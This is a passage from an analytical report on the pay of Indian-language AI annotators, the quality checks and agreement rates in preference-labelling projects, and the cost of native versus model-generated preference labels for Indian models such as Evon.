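The next table converts these to hourly figures, assuming an eight-hour day and 93 rupees to the dollar. For Karya's speech work, it uses NDTV's figure instead.

| Work | Rupees per hour | Multiple of the lowest central minimum |
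|---|---|---|
| Unskilled farm work, minimum | 60 | 1 |
| Unskilled construction, minimum | 70 | 1.2 |
| *PARIKSHA* judgments | 120 | 2.0 |
| Highest central minimum | 137 | 2.3 |
| Welo, choosing translations | 326 | 5.4 |
| Karya, speech | 455 | 7.6 |
| Outlier, Tamil ceiling | 512 | 8.6 |
| Project Lyra, Marathi | 1,395 | 23 |

Watts and colleagues write that Karya pays several times the minimum wage. Their own rate is twice the lowest minimum wage of 2026 and slightly below the highest. Minimum wages have risen since they paid it, so the multiple was somewhat larger then, but "several times" still seems too high. Because pay is per item, a slow reader who needed ten minutes for each one would earn 60 rupees an hour, the same as the minimum for unskilled farm work.

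Karya's best-known claim, made in its entry for the innovation competition MIT Solve, is that its average pay is 20 times the local minimum wage. If 455 rupees an hour is 20 times the minimum, the minimum is about 23 rupees an hour, or 182 rupees for an eight-hour day. That is less than half the central minimum for unskilled farm workers, so Karya may be using an older or lower floor. Measured against the 2026 central rates, its speech work pays between 3.3 and 7.6 times the minimum before the bonus.

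That is still a lot of money for the people Karya recruits. Nearly three quarters of its workers reported no previous income, and average income in their communities was $156 a year. A worker could earn that much in 31 hours of reading aloud or about 120 hours of comparing answers at the *PARIKSHA* rate.

### Does the annotator's location explain the difference?

Outlier provides the best test, because it has hired English speakers in both India and the United States. Its advertisement *Indian English Freelance Writer* lists average pay of $7.50 an hour for writers in India to rank answers, write stories and check facts. *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* lists an average of $25 an hour for writers in the United States to do much the same work. The American advertisement is newer and has stricter requirements, including native fluency and a degree completed or in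 progress, but these differences seem too small to explain why the pay is more than three times as high. Within India, Outlier paid the same average for English as for Malayalam and Punjabi.

Pay on Project Lyra follows a similar pattern. Welo offers $44 to US English speakers (Welo Global's *Project Lyra English (US) Culture Expert*) and $35 to Japanese speakers in Japan (Remoteleaf's *Project Lyra Japanese Culture Expert*), but $10 to $15 to speakers of Indian languages for nearly identical duties. The rate for a small European language can be close to the Indian rates. Greek speakers, for example, are offered $16.50 (Remoteleaf's *Project Lyra Greek Culture Expert*).

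Location does not fully explain the differences in pay, however. Welo Global's *Project Lyra Mandarin Culture Expert (United States)* offers people living in the United States $30, about a third less than English speakers there get. Welo Global's *Project Lyra Urdu Culture Expert* offers $15 to people in both India and Britain. Welo Global's *Project Lyra English Culture Expert* offers English speakers in Britain $38, though parts of that advertisement describe work in Canadian French and the figure may be a mistake.

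The Urdu rate may reflect where else Welo could hire more than where a particular annotator lives. Welo can find plenty of Urdu speakers in India for $15, so it has little reason to offer someone in Birmingham more. AlgorithmWatch reported that $15 was only a few cents above the British minimum wage in December 2024. Few people in Britain may accept that rate, so most of Welo's Urdu annotators may be in India even though the advertisement is also open to people in Britain. The same reasoning applies to Welo Global's *Project Lyra Bengali Culture Expert*, which has one rate for India and Bangladesh.

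Workers elsewhere can't compete for a job that must be done in New York. Welo Data's *Hindi Speakers for Audio Recording Project* offers $55 an hour for reading and speaking naturally in a recording studio, and requires no experience. Outlier pays people in India up to $7.50 for recording Telugu and Kannada, and it prefers Telugu speakers with an acting background.

The comparison is imperfect, because the New York rate has to cover travel and fixed hours for a job that offers at most eight hours of work a week. The companies and languages also differ, and reading aloud differs from judging answers. The sevenfold gap therefore overstates the effect of location. Outlier's gap for English, a little over threefold, is a better estimate.

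### Do scarce speakers earn more?

A shortage of speakers does not seem to raise pay. Welo's translation job allows a fair comparison because the task is the same in each language. It pays $3.50 for both Marathi and Assamese, though Marathi has more than five times as many native speakers in India. It pays slightly more for Odia, which has more than twice as many speakers as Assamese. Project Lyra pays less for Tamil than for Marathi or Bengali, which both have more speakers.

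Census totals may be the wrong measure, though. A vendor needs people who read the language well, understand English guidelines, own a computer and have already passed its tests. Such people may be easier to find among Hindi speakers than among Assamese speakers. Welo Global's *Assamese Quality Control Specialist* job pays $19.80, compared with $15 for its *Hindi Quality Control Specialist* job. Scarcity might explain the difference, but the jobs have different requirements, so it could also reflect a different client or a harder project.

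Demand is even harder to observe. Outlier's form of surge pricing, called Missions, raises earnings by 7.5% on average and 11% for top contributors. For a Tamil annotator earning the maximum rate, the average bonus is about 41 cents an hour. Short-term demand thus seems to change pay by much less than the $2 difference between Tamil and Gujarati.

A lack of demand may lead to a lack of work rather than lower rates. Localization Academy's *Odia Content Writer/Editor* describes comparing and rewriting AI responses but says there is no immediate project. micro1's Odia advertisement offers $40 to $95 an hour, but it leads to an interview and then a place in a talent pool, so possibly nobody has earned that rate. In *PDF Annotation & Transcription Experts*, the American recruiter Mercor says its language listings have paid $35 to $50, but the Odia listing has closed.

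### How much does the task matter?

Pay at Welo Global varies far more among its Hindi jobs than among the languages in its translation project. The *Generative AI Analyst* job pays $3.50 for reviewing and annotating AI content. Grading answers for safety, with written reasons in English, pays $7. Project Lyra pays $10, and quality control, which requires a background in linguistics, pays $15. All four jobs are for people in India.

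Harder work seems to pay more, but the difference in pay doesn't always match the difference in difficulty. The translation job requires native fluency, proficient English and a written explanation of every choice, and Welo prefers applicants with a background in linguistics or translation. Project Lyra adds rewriting and original writing, which may justify a higher rate, but it is doubtful that they justify paying four times as much in Marathi and less than three times as much in Tamil.

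Some of the difference in pay may come from the clients' budgets. Welo's translation judges work for a client that wants to generate synthetic data, presumably at a low cost per item. A client paying for original prompts and corrected answers may have a larger budget. The effect of budget can't be separated from that of task difficulty using the advertisements alone, because each project has its own task and probably its own client.

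Differences in the work also weaken the starkest pay comparison on Outlier, between Korean and Gujarati. *Your Korean Conversational Skills Earn $31/hr While Shaping How AI Speaks Tomorrow* offers four times the maximum Gujarati rate. But the Korean speakers improvise live conversations with a voice model, score recordings and explain their scores in detail, while the Gujarati speakers work with text. The Korean speakers also live in a much richer country, so we can't tell from these two advertisements how much of the gap is due to the language itself.

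Work in English can also pay poorly in India. Welo Data's *Freelance Maps Reviewer* role offers English speakers there $3.30 an hour to judge search results on a map, less than Welo pays for choosing between Assamese translations.

### Can buyers simply set the price?

When workers have few other places to sell the same skill, a company can pay them less than the work is worth to it and still fill its projects. Welo's flat $3.50 across seven languages and Outlier's $7.50 average for Malayalam, Punjabi and Indian English in 2025 both fit this explanation. Separate markets for each language would be unlikely to produce exactly the same rate, so the companies probably choose a rate for India first and adjust it only when they have trouble recruiting.

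Kässi and Melia studied Indian workers on online platforms and found that about two-thirds could not get any jobs. Those who did usually worked only a few hours a week, but their typical wages were five to six times the average hourly wage of a new graduate. A vendor has little need to raise its offer when so many people are waiting for work that pays well by local standards.

Annotators also have little bargaining power. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier requires them to sign nondisclosure agreements, uses code names for clients and forbids them to discuss who the clients might be. A Tamil annotator who doesn't know the client or the other annotators can hardly find out what the labels are worth.

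Still, vendors that competed fiercely for annotators would also pay less in India than in the United States, because other jobs in India pay less, so low pay alone does not prove that vendors have unusual power over wages. OpenTrain's $20 for Malayalam suggests that at least some buyers outbid the rest. Such offers should draw people away from a $3.50 job unless the offers are rare, last only a few weeks or go to more qualified applicants, all of which are plausible.

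The stronger evidence for buyer power is the range of rates within Marathi. Welo could recruit native Marathi speakers at $3.50 for one client and apparently chose to pay $15 for another. If the same people qualify for both projects, those who take the lower-paid one either do not know about the other or cannot get into it. Settling this would require knowing how many people applied to each project and what each client paid.

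### From the advertised rate to earnings

Annotators spend part of their time on work that pays a reduced rate or nothing. Outlier states that lower rates may apply during onboarding and when a task runs over its time limit. Workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that training and meetings at Outlier were mostly unpaid. One British annotator on $15 an hour spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour.

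AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were not paid for 7.8 of them, or 34%. If the same share of hours were unpaid at Outlier, a Tamil annotator's maximum rate of $5.50 an hour would fall to about $3.60, and a Gujarati annotator's $7.50 would fall to just under $5. These figures are only illustrative because the study did not measure Outlier's annotators in India.

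One Indian worker had earned $20 to $30 for about 15 hours of comparing answers, or roughly $1.30 to $2 an hour, when Outlier suspended the worker's account over an alleged policy violation and paid nothing. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft. One anonymous worker's report cannot show how often this happens, but it shows how far earnings can fall below an advertised rate.

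Few annotators work full time, even when payment goes smoothly. At the top Tamil rate, someone working Outlier's usual five to ten hours a week earns $27.50 to $55 if every hour is paid. A Marathi speaker would earn about $1,200 for a full four weeks on Project Lyra if there were 20 hours of work each week.

These figures are workers' pay, not what vendors charge model builders. Vendors keep their charges mostly secret, and those charges also have to cover recruitment, testing, software, management and profit. Checking alone could double the cost. If an Assamese reviewer on $19.80 an hour spent 15 minutes checking each hour of work by an annotator on $3.50 an hour, the review would cost $4.95, more than the labels.

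## How is quality checked, and how far do native speakers agree?

Checking a label in Assamese can cost more than producing it, so vendors have good reason to stop careless work before it reaches a reviewer. Their advertisements mention little beyond the entry test, but two papers describe in detail the other checks their research teams used. One is *PARIKSHA*, by Watts and colleagues. The other is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), which covers *Community Alignment*, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in India, Brazil, France, Italy and the United States.

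### Tests, training and pilots

An entry test keeps out people who cannot read the language or follow instructions. It does not catch annotators who pass and later stop paying attention, and it measures only the skills the vendor thought to test.

*Community Alignment* illustrates the second problem. In the other four countries, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that annotators were native speakers of the country's language. In India they assigned each person to Hindi or English, whichever the person knew better. They class 26% of the 1,192 Indian annotators as Dravidian, the group whose languages include Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. Many of these people probably judged answers in a second language. They may read it well enough to pass a proficiency test, but their labels are not strictly native preferences.

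Roughly half of the Indian annotators seem to have worked in Hindi. In the whole dataset, 66% of comparisons were not in English. If people in every country made the same number of comparisons, that implies about 640 Indians worked in Hindi and 550 in English. All of them needed some English, because they had to read the instructions and explain their choices in it.

Training can correct misunderstandings that an entry test does not. Each *Community Alignment* annotator completed ten practice tasks with the same structure as the real ones and could ask questions during them. But training can also teach annotators the trainer's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. A vendor that drills its annotators in a detailed rubric will probably get higher agreement, but part of that agreement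 will reflect how well they learned the rubric.

A pilot tests the instructions more than it tests the annotators, and Watts and colleagues changed their guidelines and training after theirs. In the main study, they asked three annotators per language how the work had gone. Most had understood the comparison task and found it simple, although most had never worked with a language model's answers before. Some found the idea of a hallucination, a fact the model has invented, hard to grasp. In Odia and Tamil, the answers contained so many grammatical errors that annotators struggled to read them, a problem that a pilot in Hindi alone would probably have missed.

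### Items with known answers

Vendors can check annotators' work by mixing in items with known answers. In one of *Community Alignment*'s attention tests, the prompt asks for an essay for a school science project. One response is an essay and the other three are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke, so anyone who reads the responses will pass.

Zhang and colleagues removed people who failed two such tests. But the tests made up only 9.4% of the training tasks, so people saw about one in every ten tasks on average. Someone choosing at random among four responses would fail a test 75% of the time but would seldom see two. If the tests were placed at random, the rule would catch only about 15% of random choosers during training.

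The team also screened annotators in groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could move on to the main work only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests. This standard is fairly loose, because if careful people always pass, a group could reach 85% with one in five members choosing at random.

These tests are also too easy to reveal weak language skills. A person with poor Hindi can still tell an essay from a recipe. A vendor could write harder items, such as two Tamil answers that differ only in whether the verb endings are right. To test warmth or formality this way, it would first have to decide which style is correct, and it would then be removing native speakers who prefer another.

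### Repeating pairs with the answers swapped

One way to check quality without a correct answer is to show annotators the same pair twice, with the answers in opposite positions. Watts and colleagues did this with 10% of their pairs.

Native speakers on the research team and at Karya wrote 20 prompts in each of ten languages: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Within each language, the project compared every pair of models on every prompt. The 20 Hindi models formed 190 pairs, which gave 3,800 comparisons. The ten languages together had 19,720 comparisons, and the repeats brought the total to 21,690. Three annotators judged each comparison, giving about 65,000 choices.

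On average, annotators gave the same verdict in over 90% of the repeated pairs. This is good evidence against one kind of carelessness, always tapping A, because an annotator who did that would pick a different answer whenever the order changed.

These consistency checks do not expose habits unrelated to the position of the answers. Someone who calls every pair a tie or always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Watts and colleagues found that people slightly preferred longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because very long answers often contained gibberish.

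The 90% figure may also overstate how consistent individual annotators are. The verdict is probably the majority choice of the three people, so one of them can tap at random without changing it if the other two agree. To find that person, a vendor would have to compare each annotator's own choices on the repeats.

### Three labels per pair

Collecting several labels for each pair limits the effect of one careless annotator. The benefit can be estimated by assuming that there are only two options, one of them is correct, and annotators make mistakes independently. If two annotators match 70% of the time, each must be right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 91% of the time, and a majority of five 95%. The fourth and fifth labels cost as much as the second and third but add four points instead of nine.

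Majority voting fails when most annotators make the same mistake. When both answers to a question had been separately graded as containing invented facts, people comparing them still chose a winner 53% of the time. Some of those choices were probably sensible, since one invention can be worse than another. But a reward model trained on them learns that an answer with invented facts was preferred.

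Agreement on *PARIKSHA*'s comparisons was lower for cultural prompts than for the rest:

| Prompts | Two annotators match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 0.54 |
| Cultural | 67% | 0.50 |
| Health and finance | 73% | 0.57 |

When all three annotators agree, every pair of them matches, but when they split two to one, only one pair in three does. An average of 70% therefore means that all three agreed on between 55% and 70% of the comparisons. At least one annotator disagreed with the others on the remaining 30% or more, which the majority label doesn't show.

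Annotators can reasonably disagree about what a good answer to the cultural prompts should include. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors do not rise in Karnataka's politics as they do in neighboring states, and one Telugu prompt is about why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Annotators may also know different facts about the custom, which would lower agreement too. Each language has only ten cultural prompts, so a few awkward ones could account for much of the gap.

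### Does agreement differ by language?

On a second task, grading single answers, kappa was 0.49 overall, and Watts and colleagues found similar agreement in all ten languages. On comparisons, people agreed more with each other than with a model judge in every language except Hindi and Kannada. People may have disagreed more in those two languages, or the model may have done better in them.

Comparing kappas across languages would be risky in any case, because the answers were much easier to compare in some languages than in others. Annotators scored each answer out of 5 for its language, its usefulness and the absence of invented facts. Some models scored close to zero, and almost anyone can tell a good answer from gibberish. The last column below, calculated from the published grades, gives the share of comparisons that involved at least one model with an average score under 1.

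| Language | Comparisons | Best model's average score | Share involving a model under 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4,180 | 4.95 | 10% |
| Telugu | 2,310 | 4.85 | 37% |
| Kannada | 2,002 | 4.25 | 40% |
| Tamil | 2,002 | 4.65 | 40% |
| Gujarati | 1,715 | 4.25 | 42% |
| Punjabi | 1,715 | 4.70 | 42% |
| Bengali | 2,310 | 4.35 | 48% |
| Malayalam | 2,002 | 4.15 | 51% |
| Marathi | 1,452 | 4.70 | 58% |
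| Odia | 2,002 | 3.30 | 69% |

Weak models probably raised agreement overall among Odia annotators. More than two thirds of the Odia comparisons included a model that could barely write the language, while Hindi annotators mostly compared readable answers. Some comparisons with these models were still hard to judge, because two bad answers should count as a tie and annotators may disagree about what counts as bad.

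Agreement will probably be lower than 0.54 when native speakers compare two answers from a good current model for training data, even if they work as carefully as *PARIKSHA*'s annotators did. Two answers from the developer's own model tend to be close in quality. The models in *PARIKSHA* also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones produce far less gibberish in Indian languages.

### Telling error from real disagreement

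When three annotators split two to one, the dissenter may have misread an answer or may have different taste, and three labels are too few to tell which. Three annotators will split 27% of the time on a pair where 90% of speakers would choose answer A, and 72% of the time on a pair where only 60% would, so a split is weak evidence that speakers are divided. Ten annotators make the two cases easier to separate, because at least three will be in the minority about 7% of the time on the first pair and 82% of the time on the second.

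*Community Alignment* has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, across all its languages. Zhang and colleagues published each person's choices, not only a majority label. Annotators explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons, which can help distinguish differences in preference from errors. One person preferred a response for its measured advice and for recognizing that each child develops at their own pace. Another parent might want firmer advice, and neither would be mistaken. If the annotator had praised a statistic that the response did not contain, the label would look like an error.

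The responses that annotators are offered also affect which disagreements can appear. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, such as religious faith or deference to parents. When they instead asked the model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. People choosing among four nearly identical responses have to decide on trivial grounds, so their disagreements look like noise even when they hold quite different values.

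A survey that the same team commissioned from the polling company YouGov gives some idea of how divided Indians are. It covered 3,000 people in each of the five countries, matched to the national population. Half of the Indians took it in Hindi and half in English. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses, most of them chosen to differ in how traditional they were or how much weight they gave to security over self-expression. Opinions varied widely within every country but differed little between countries.

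Part of that spread is chance, because each person's score on either dimension came from about seven prompts, and even people who chose at random would get somewhat different scores. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that all disagreement among Indian annotators is error. It also suggests that on everyday questions a builder may learn more by sampling widely within India than by treating Indians as if they shared one set of values.

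*Community Alignment* sampled a narrower group. Among its Indian annotators, 69% were men, 74% were aged 18 to 34, and about 82% had finished college. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 775 Indians balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. Agreement among mostly young, educated annotators may not reflect agreement across the country.

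Another weakness of the shared prompts as a source of native preferences is that a language model wrote them in English and professional translators put them into Hindi and the other languages. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, but those don't come with ten independent judgments.

### Review by a senior annotator

A reviewer can find mistakes that no automatic check can detect, such as a label that favors a response with the wrong medicine dose, but the time this takes limits how much can be reviewed. If each spoken reason in *PARIKSHA* lasted 15 seconds, listening to all of them once would take about 270 hours.

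Zhang and colleagues reviewed samples instead. During training, auditors and the vendor's managers read the explanations in more than 1,000 conversations and rated them high, medium or low. A group could move on only if at least 85% were medium or better. The team repeated the audits during the main work and removed people who kept giving poor explanations.

An audit of this kind checks whether annotators can justify their choices in English. A Hindi speaker who chooses well but writes clumsy English could get a low rating, while a fluent writer could defend a careless choice. Reviewers who read Hindi would avoid this problem, though they might overrule an annotator whose Hindi differs from theirs. Having two reviewers check the same sample separately would at least show how much the ratings depend on the reviewer.

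### How *Pragyaan*'s annotators revised machine-written text

For *Pragyaan*, the Indian company Krutrim used a language model to translate English prompts and responses, some of which a model had also written. A team of 50 in-house annotators then edited the translations.

Each draft came with a specification that set the difficulty of the prompt, the number of turns in the conversation, whether the content was safe, and how Indian it should be. Depending on that last setting, a general question about breakfast might call for pancakes and cereal or for idli and poha. Annotators accepted drafts that met their specifications, corrected those with small faults and rewrote those with large faults. They could also change the specification to fit the text. If a new response would take too long to write, they sent the prompt back to the model.

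The model's draft translations needed work. Annotators scored a small sample of them from 1 to 5. Hindi scored 4.92 for completeness, so the model left out very little. Grammar scores were lower, and the highest were 3.62 for Telugu, 3.60 for Hindi and 3.55 for Punjabi.

The language guidelines cover details that a model often gets wrong. Hindi sentences should end with a vertical bar (।) instead of a full stop, and computer code should stay as it is. A grammar-correction exercise must still contain mistakes in Hindi, so the annotator must add some if the translation has removed them.

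Register gets less attention. For the word "variable," the guidelines list both चर, which comes from Sanskrit, and वैरिएबल, the English word in Devanagari letters, without specifying which to prefer. The translation model's instructions specify text for educated readers in academic or professional settings, so its drafts start out formal. An annotator who wants everyday Hindi has to change sentences that contain no errors, and may well leave them alone when short of time. *PARIKSHA*'s annotators tended to prefer colloquial answers, so the formal drafts could push the dataset away from what many speakers like.

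Under the content guidelines, annotators should also reject false claims and, among accurate responses, favor the more concise and precise. These rules are sensible for editing, but a label based on them records how well a response meets Krutrim's standards rather than the annotator's own preference. Revisions also have no simple agreement measure like kappa, because two editors can improve the same paragraph in different ways. A buyer would need a new group of native speakers to compare the edited responses with the drafts.

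### Does higher pay buy better labels?

*Community Alignment* paid from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Even the lowest rate is more than 20 times what Karya's workers earned on *PARIKSHA*. *Community Alignment* still removed over 350 people for repeatedly failing quality checks, about one for every ten who remained in the dataset.

High pay evidently does not eliminate careless work. It may reduce it, since the team might have had to remove more people at $5 an hour, but it could also attract people who rush through as many tasks as they can. *PARIKSHA*'s consistent verdicts at a low rate don't settle whether higher pay reduces careless work, because the two projects differed in their tasks, checks and the people they hired.

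Neither team varied pay to measure its effect on the labels. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning Marathi speakers, for example, to two groups and paying each group a different rate to label the same pairs. They could then compare the groups' scores on attention tests and their consistency when pairs are repeated with the responses swapped. This would cost little compared with a full annotation project.

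### Pasted machine output

An annotator can also copy both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. The buyer then receives the chatbot's preference instead of the native speaker's. Zhang and colleagues removed people they suspected of writing explanations with AI tools and people who repeatedly pasted the same feedback, but they don't report how many were in either group.

Chatbot use is easier to detect in annotators' written explanations than in their choices, because chatbot prose has recognizable habits, while a choice looks the same whether a person or a chatbot made it. But in India, a chatbot-written explanation doesn't prove that a chatbot also made the choice. An annotator may read two Hindi answers carefully and use a chatbot only to put the reason into good English, because the project requires English. Removing that annotator would lose the buyer an honest label from a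 native speaker.

*PARIKSHA* collects spoken reasons, which avoids some of this as long as annotators speak their own language. Talking for a few seconds is quicker than consulting a chatbot, so annotators gain less by cheating. A determined annotator could still read a chatbot's answer aloud, and a reviewer would have to notice that it sounded like reading.

The other checks offer little protection against annotators who use chatbots. A good chatbot passes attention tests and usually makes the same choice when the order of the answers is swapped. If two of the three annotators on a pair use the same chatbot, they will usually agree and outvote the third, who may be the only one who read the answers. Their kappa will rise even though the labels get worse. A vendor that suspects this could have some annotators rejudge a sample of their pairs under supervision and see whether their choices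 change.

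## Does price push model builders toward translated or synthetic preferences?

A language model could label the 98,744 preference pairs that the Indian company Gnani made for its Evon model for around $50. Native speakers would earn at least $10,600 for the same work, and probably several times that. If an annotator pastes the two answers into a chatbot, the buyer pays far more for the label than it would have by using the chatbot directly.

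Price probably matters when a builder needs hundreds of thousands of judgments, but it explains less than the size of the price gap suggests. NVIDIA paid people to label answers in Japanese and German but not in Hindi, although annotators in India cost much less. The Indian builders that rely on machine judgments mostly give other reasons, or none.

### How Gnani made Evon's preference pairs

All the rewards in the released Evon's reinforcement learning came from automatic checks of mathematics answers, multiple-choice answers, structured data formatting and office tool use. Gnani also trained a model judge to cover open-ended answers, which required preference pairs as training data.

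*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* used some prompts from existing instructions in Indian languages and translated the rest from English prompts in the style of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA. The main text gives native and translated prompts "in a 70:30 ratio", which suggests that most were native, but the appendix gives 70:30 as the ratio of translated to native. The appendix is more explicit, so most prompts were probably translated.

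Gemini Flash then compared two models' answers to each prompt and labeled all but 417 of the pairs. Gnani had translated its English prompts into eight Indian languages, but the finished pairs cover only Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, with about 24,700 pairs per language if split evenly. These pairs made up 72.4% of the examples Gnani used to train its judge.

Gnani used HelpSteer3's format and procedure but none of its data, and it had a model choose the better answer instead of people. The company doesn't explain that change. It says only that it had to build an Indian-language preference set before it could train the judge. Price may have been the reason for using a model, but that is an inference.

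### What other Indian builders do

Pragyaan-Align, the preference half of Krutrim's *Pragyaan*, contains 100,000 examples, split equally among ten languages and among ten kinds of task. Every example is a single exchange with a safe answer. Average response length varies by language and task, from 137 to 539 words for preferred responses and 154 to 466 for rejected ones.

Almost all of this text began in English. Krutrim considered 57 existing datasets as sources for its two *Pragyaan* collections. It is unclear who chose the preferred responses. The researchers say they had annotators edit machine drafts because datasets written by people are hard to scale, and because editing is more efficient and gives better quality than translation or generation alone.

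Krutrim used direct preference optimization for its chat model Krutrim-2 but does not say where the preferences came from. The company partly blames synthetic text on the web for an earlier problem, in which its first model sometimes named another AI lab as its developer.

Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes how the company further trained an open French model. The team selected 3.7 million English prompts and turned about a third of them into examples in ten Indian languages, 28% in Hindi and 8% in each of the others. It found existing models for scoring answers inaccurate, especially in the smaller languages. So it had four models answer 30,000 prompts, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade all 120,000 answers from 0 to 9, and trained its own scorer on the grades.

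Sarvam-M's reinforcement learning used only rewards that a program can check. For school mathematics, 40% of the problems were in English, 40% in Indian languages in their own scripts, and 20% in Indian languages in Latin letters. Human experts in each of the ten languages oversaw the training of the translation models. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, describes the model's labeling method as a mix of human and automated but does not say what the people labeled.

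For two later models, Sarvam AI combined automatic checks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* does not say who applied the rubrics. A model almost certainly did, because reinforcement learning produces far too many answers for people to grade.

BharatGen, a government-backed project, used models to judge the quality of Hindi. According to *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), the team had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 turn Indian books, speeches and transcripts into questions and answers. Another Chinese model, Qwen, scored the examples for relevance, fluency, helpfulness and how well the answer fit the question, and the team kept only those with full marks on all four. The paper describes no preference stage, so these scores served part of the purpose that preference data might otherwise have served. *Param2-17B-Thinking*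 (2026), the official listing for a newer BharatGen model covering 22 Indian languages, has no information about preference data.

### NVIDIA paid for human labels in 13 other languages

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 40,476 preference pairs, each judged by three to five people. The multilingual part has 8,063 pairs in 13 languages, none of them Indian: Chinese (30.2% of these pairs), Korean (10.4%), French, Spanish, Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian.

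The prompts seem to be the cause. NVIDIA took them from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, and roughly kept each language's share of that collection. Dutch makes up 2.4% of the multilingual pairs, though it has far fewer native speakers than Telugu. ChatGPT was weaker in most languages then, and Indians who used it may have written mainly in English.

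Annotators' pay is very unlikely to have kept NVIDIA from including Hindi. A Hindi portion as large as the Korean one would have about 840 pairs. At three labels per pair, five minutes per label and $7.50 an hour, the annotators would earn about $1,600 in total. Project Lyra pays far more for Japanese than for Hindi, so NVIDIA's Japanese labels probably cost more than Hindi ones would have. If price decided which languages were added, Indian languages should be among the first that a company like NVIDIA adds.

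A builder may compare the price of a label with what it expects to earn from speakers of the language. Japanese customers may be worth much more to NVIDIA than Telugu ones, so even an inexpensive Telugu label could look like poor value. The team does not give this reason, and it may not have made any such calculation for a research dataset.

Other global labs publish less about their data. Anthropic says it has improved its training data in ten Indian languages but does not say whether that included preferences. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to annotate data, even though they have the strongest models. Outlier advertises for people to rank answers in Tamil, which suggests that at least some of its clients want native preferences. If those clients are mostly large American labs, rich companies are buying what smaller Indian ones do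 without, as one would expect if price mattered. But Outlier keeps its clients' names secret, so outsiders cannot check.

### What native labels would have cost Gnani

Native speakers would have needed about 8,200 hours to label each of Evon's 98,744 pairs once, if they had worked at the pace of Karya's workers on *PARIKSHA*, about five minutes per item. The table shows what the annotators would have earned in total at several of the rates that companies have paid or advertised in India.

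| Pay | One label per pair | Three labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rupees per pair (*PARIKSHA*) | $10,600 (987,000 rupees) | $31,900 |
| $3.50 an hour (Welo, choosing translations) | $28,800 | $86,400 |
| $5.50 an hour (Outlier, Tamil ceiling) | $45,300 | $135,800 |
| $7.50 an hour (Outlier, Malayalam average) | $61,700 | $185,100 |
| $10 an hour (Project Lyra, Hindi and Tamil) | $82,300 | $246,900 |

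These figures leave out the vendor's markup. If a vendor charged three times what it paid its annotators, three labels per pair at $7.50 an hour would cost Gnani about $555,000. The time per pair is also uncertain, since careful fact-checking or answers longer than those in *PARIKSHA* would take more than five minutes.

The cost of a model's labels can be estimated from the introductory price of Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, though Gnani used a different model. Sarvam AI charges 10 rupees per million input tokens and 25 rupees per million output tokens. If a judge read 3,000 tokens per pair, including its instructions, and wrote 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict, each pair would cost 0.0425 rupees. All 98,744 pairs would cost about 4,200 rupees, or $45.

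The lowest human figure is about 235 times as high. Even if Gnani's judge cost a hundred times this estimate, its labels would cost $4,500, less than half of what Karya's workers would earn at 10 rupees per pair. Both methods also need answers to compare, but generating two 300-word answers to every prompt would add only about $56 at the same prices.

Gnani's spending on computing gives a rough idea of whether it could have afforded native labels. It recorded about 53,200 chip-hours on NVIDIA H200s for the released Evon, including about 17,200 for training on example conversations and only 763 for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $3 an hour, the total would be about $160,000, of which reinforcement learning would account for about $2,300.

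One native label per pair would therefore cost 7% of the computing bill at *PARIKSHA*'s rate and 39% at $7.50 an hour. Three labels at the higher rate would cost more than the computing itself. The actual computing bill was higher, because the recorded hours exclude discarded runs, tests and the experiments with the judge. Including salaries would make the labels a still smaller share of the total. Gnani could probably have paid for one native label per pair, but three labels through a vendor would have been a major expense for a model it did not plan to release.

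The comparison with the cost of reinforcement learning alone may matter more inside a company. A team that spent about $2,300 on computing for its training run would have trouble justifying even $10,600 for labels. This is speculation about how builders set budgets, but it would explain why a cost that is small for the whole project could still deter a team.

### Do Indian scripts make machine labels expensive?

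Model companies charge by the token, and models split words in Indian languages into more tokens than necessary. Gnani measured this on 2,000 text samples per language. The first column of figures below is for the NVIDIA model that Gnani started from. The second is for Evon, after Gnani added 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary. The last is for Evon on text that a program had rewritten in Latin letters.

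| Language | NVIDIA's model, tokens per word | Evon, tokens per word | Evon, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.05 | 1.66 | 2.73 |
| Bengali | 3.06 | 2.14 | 3.36 |
| Gujarati | 3.61 | 1.91 | 3.17 |
| Kannada | 3.86 | 2.34 | 4.22 |
| Malayalam | 4.97 | 2.77 | 4.96 |
| Marathi | 3.10 | 1.94 | 3.77 |
| Tamil | 3.77 | 2.29 | 5.96 |
| Telugu | 3.96 | 2.37 | 4.06 |
| Average | 3.55 | 2.18 | 4.03 |

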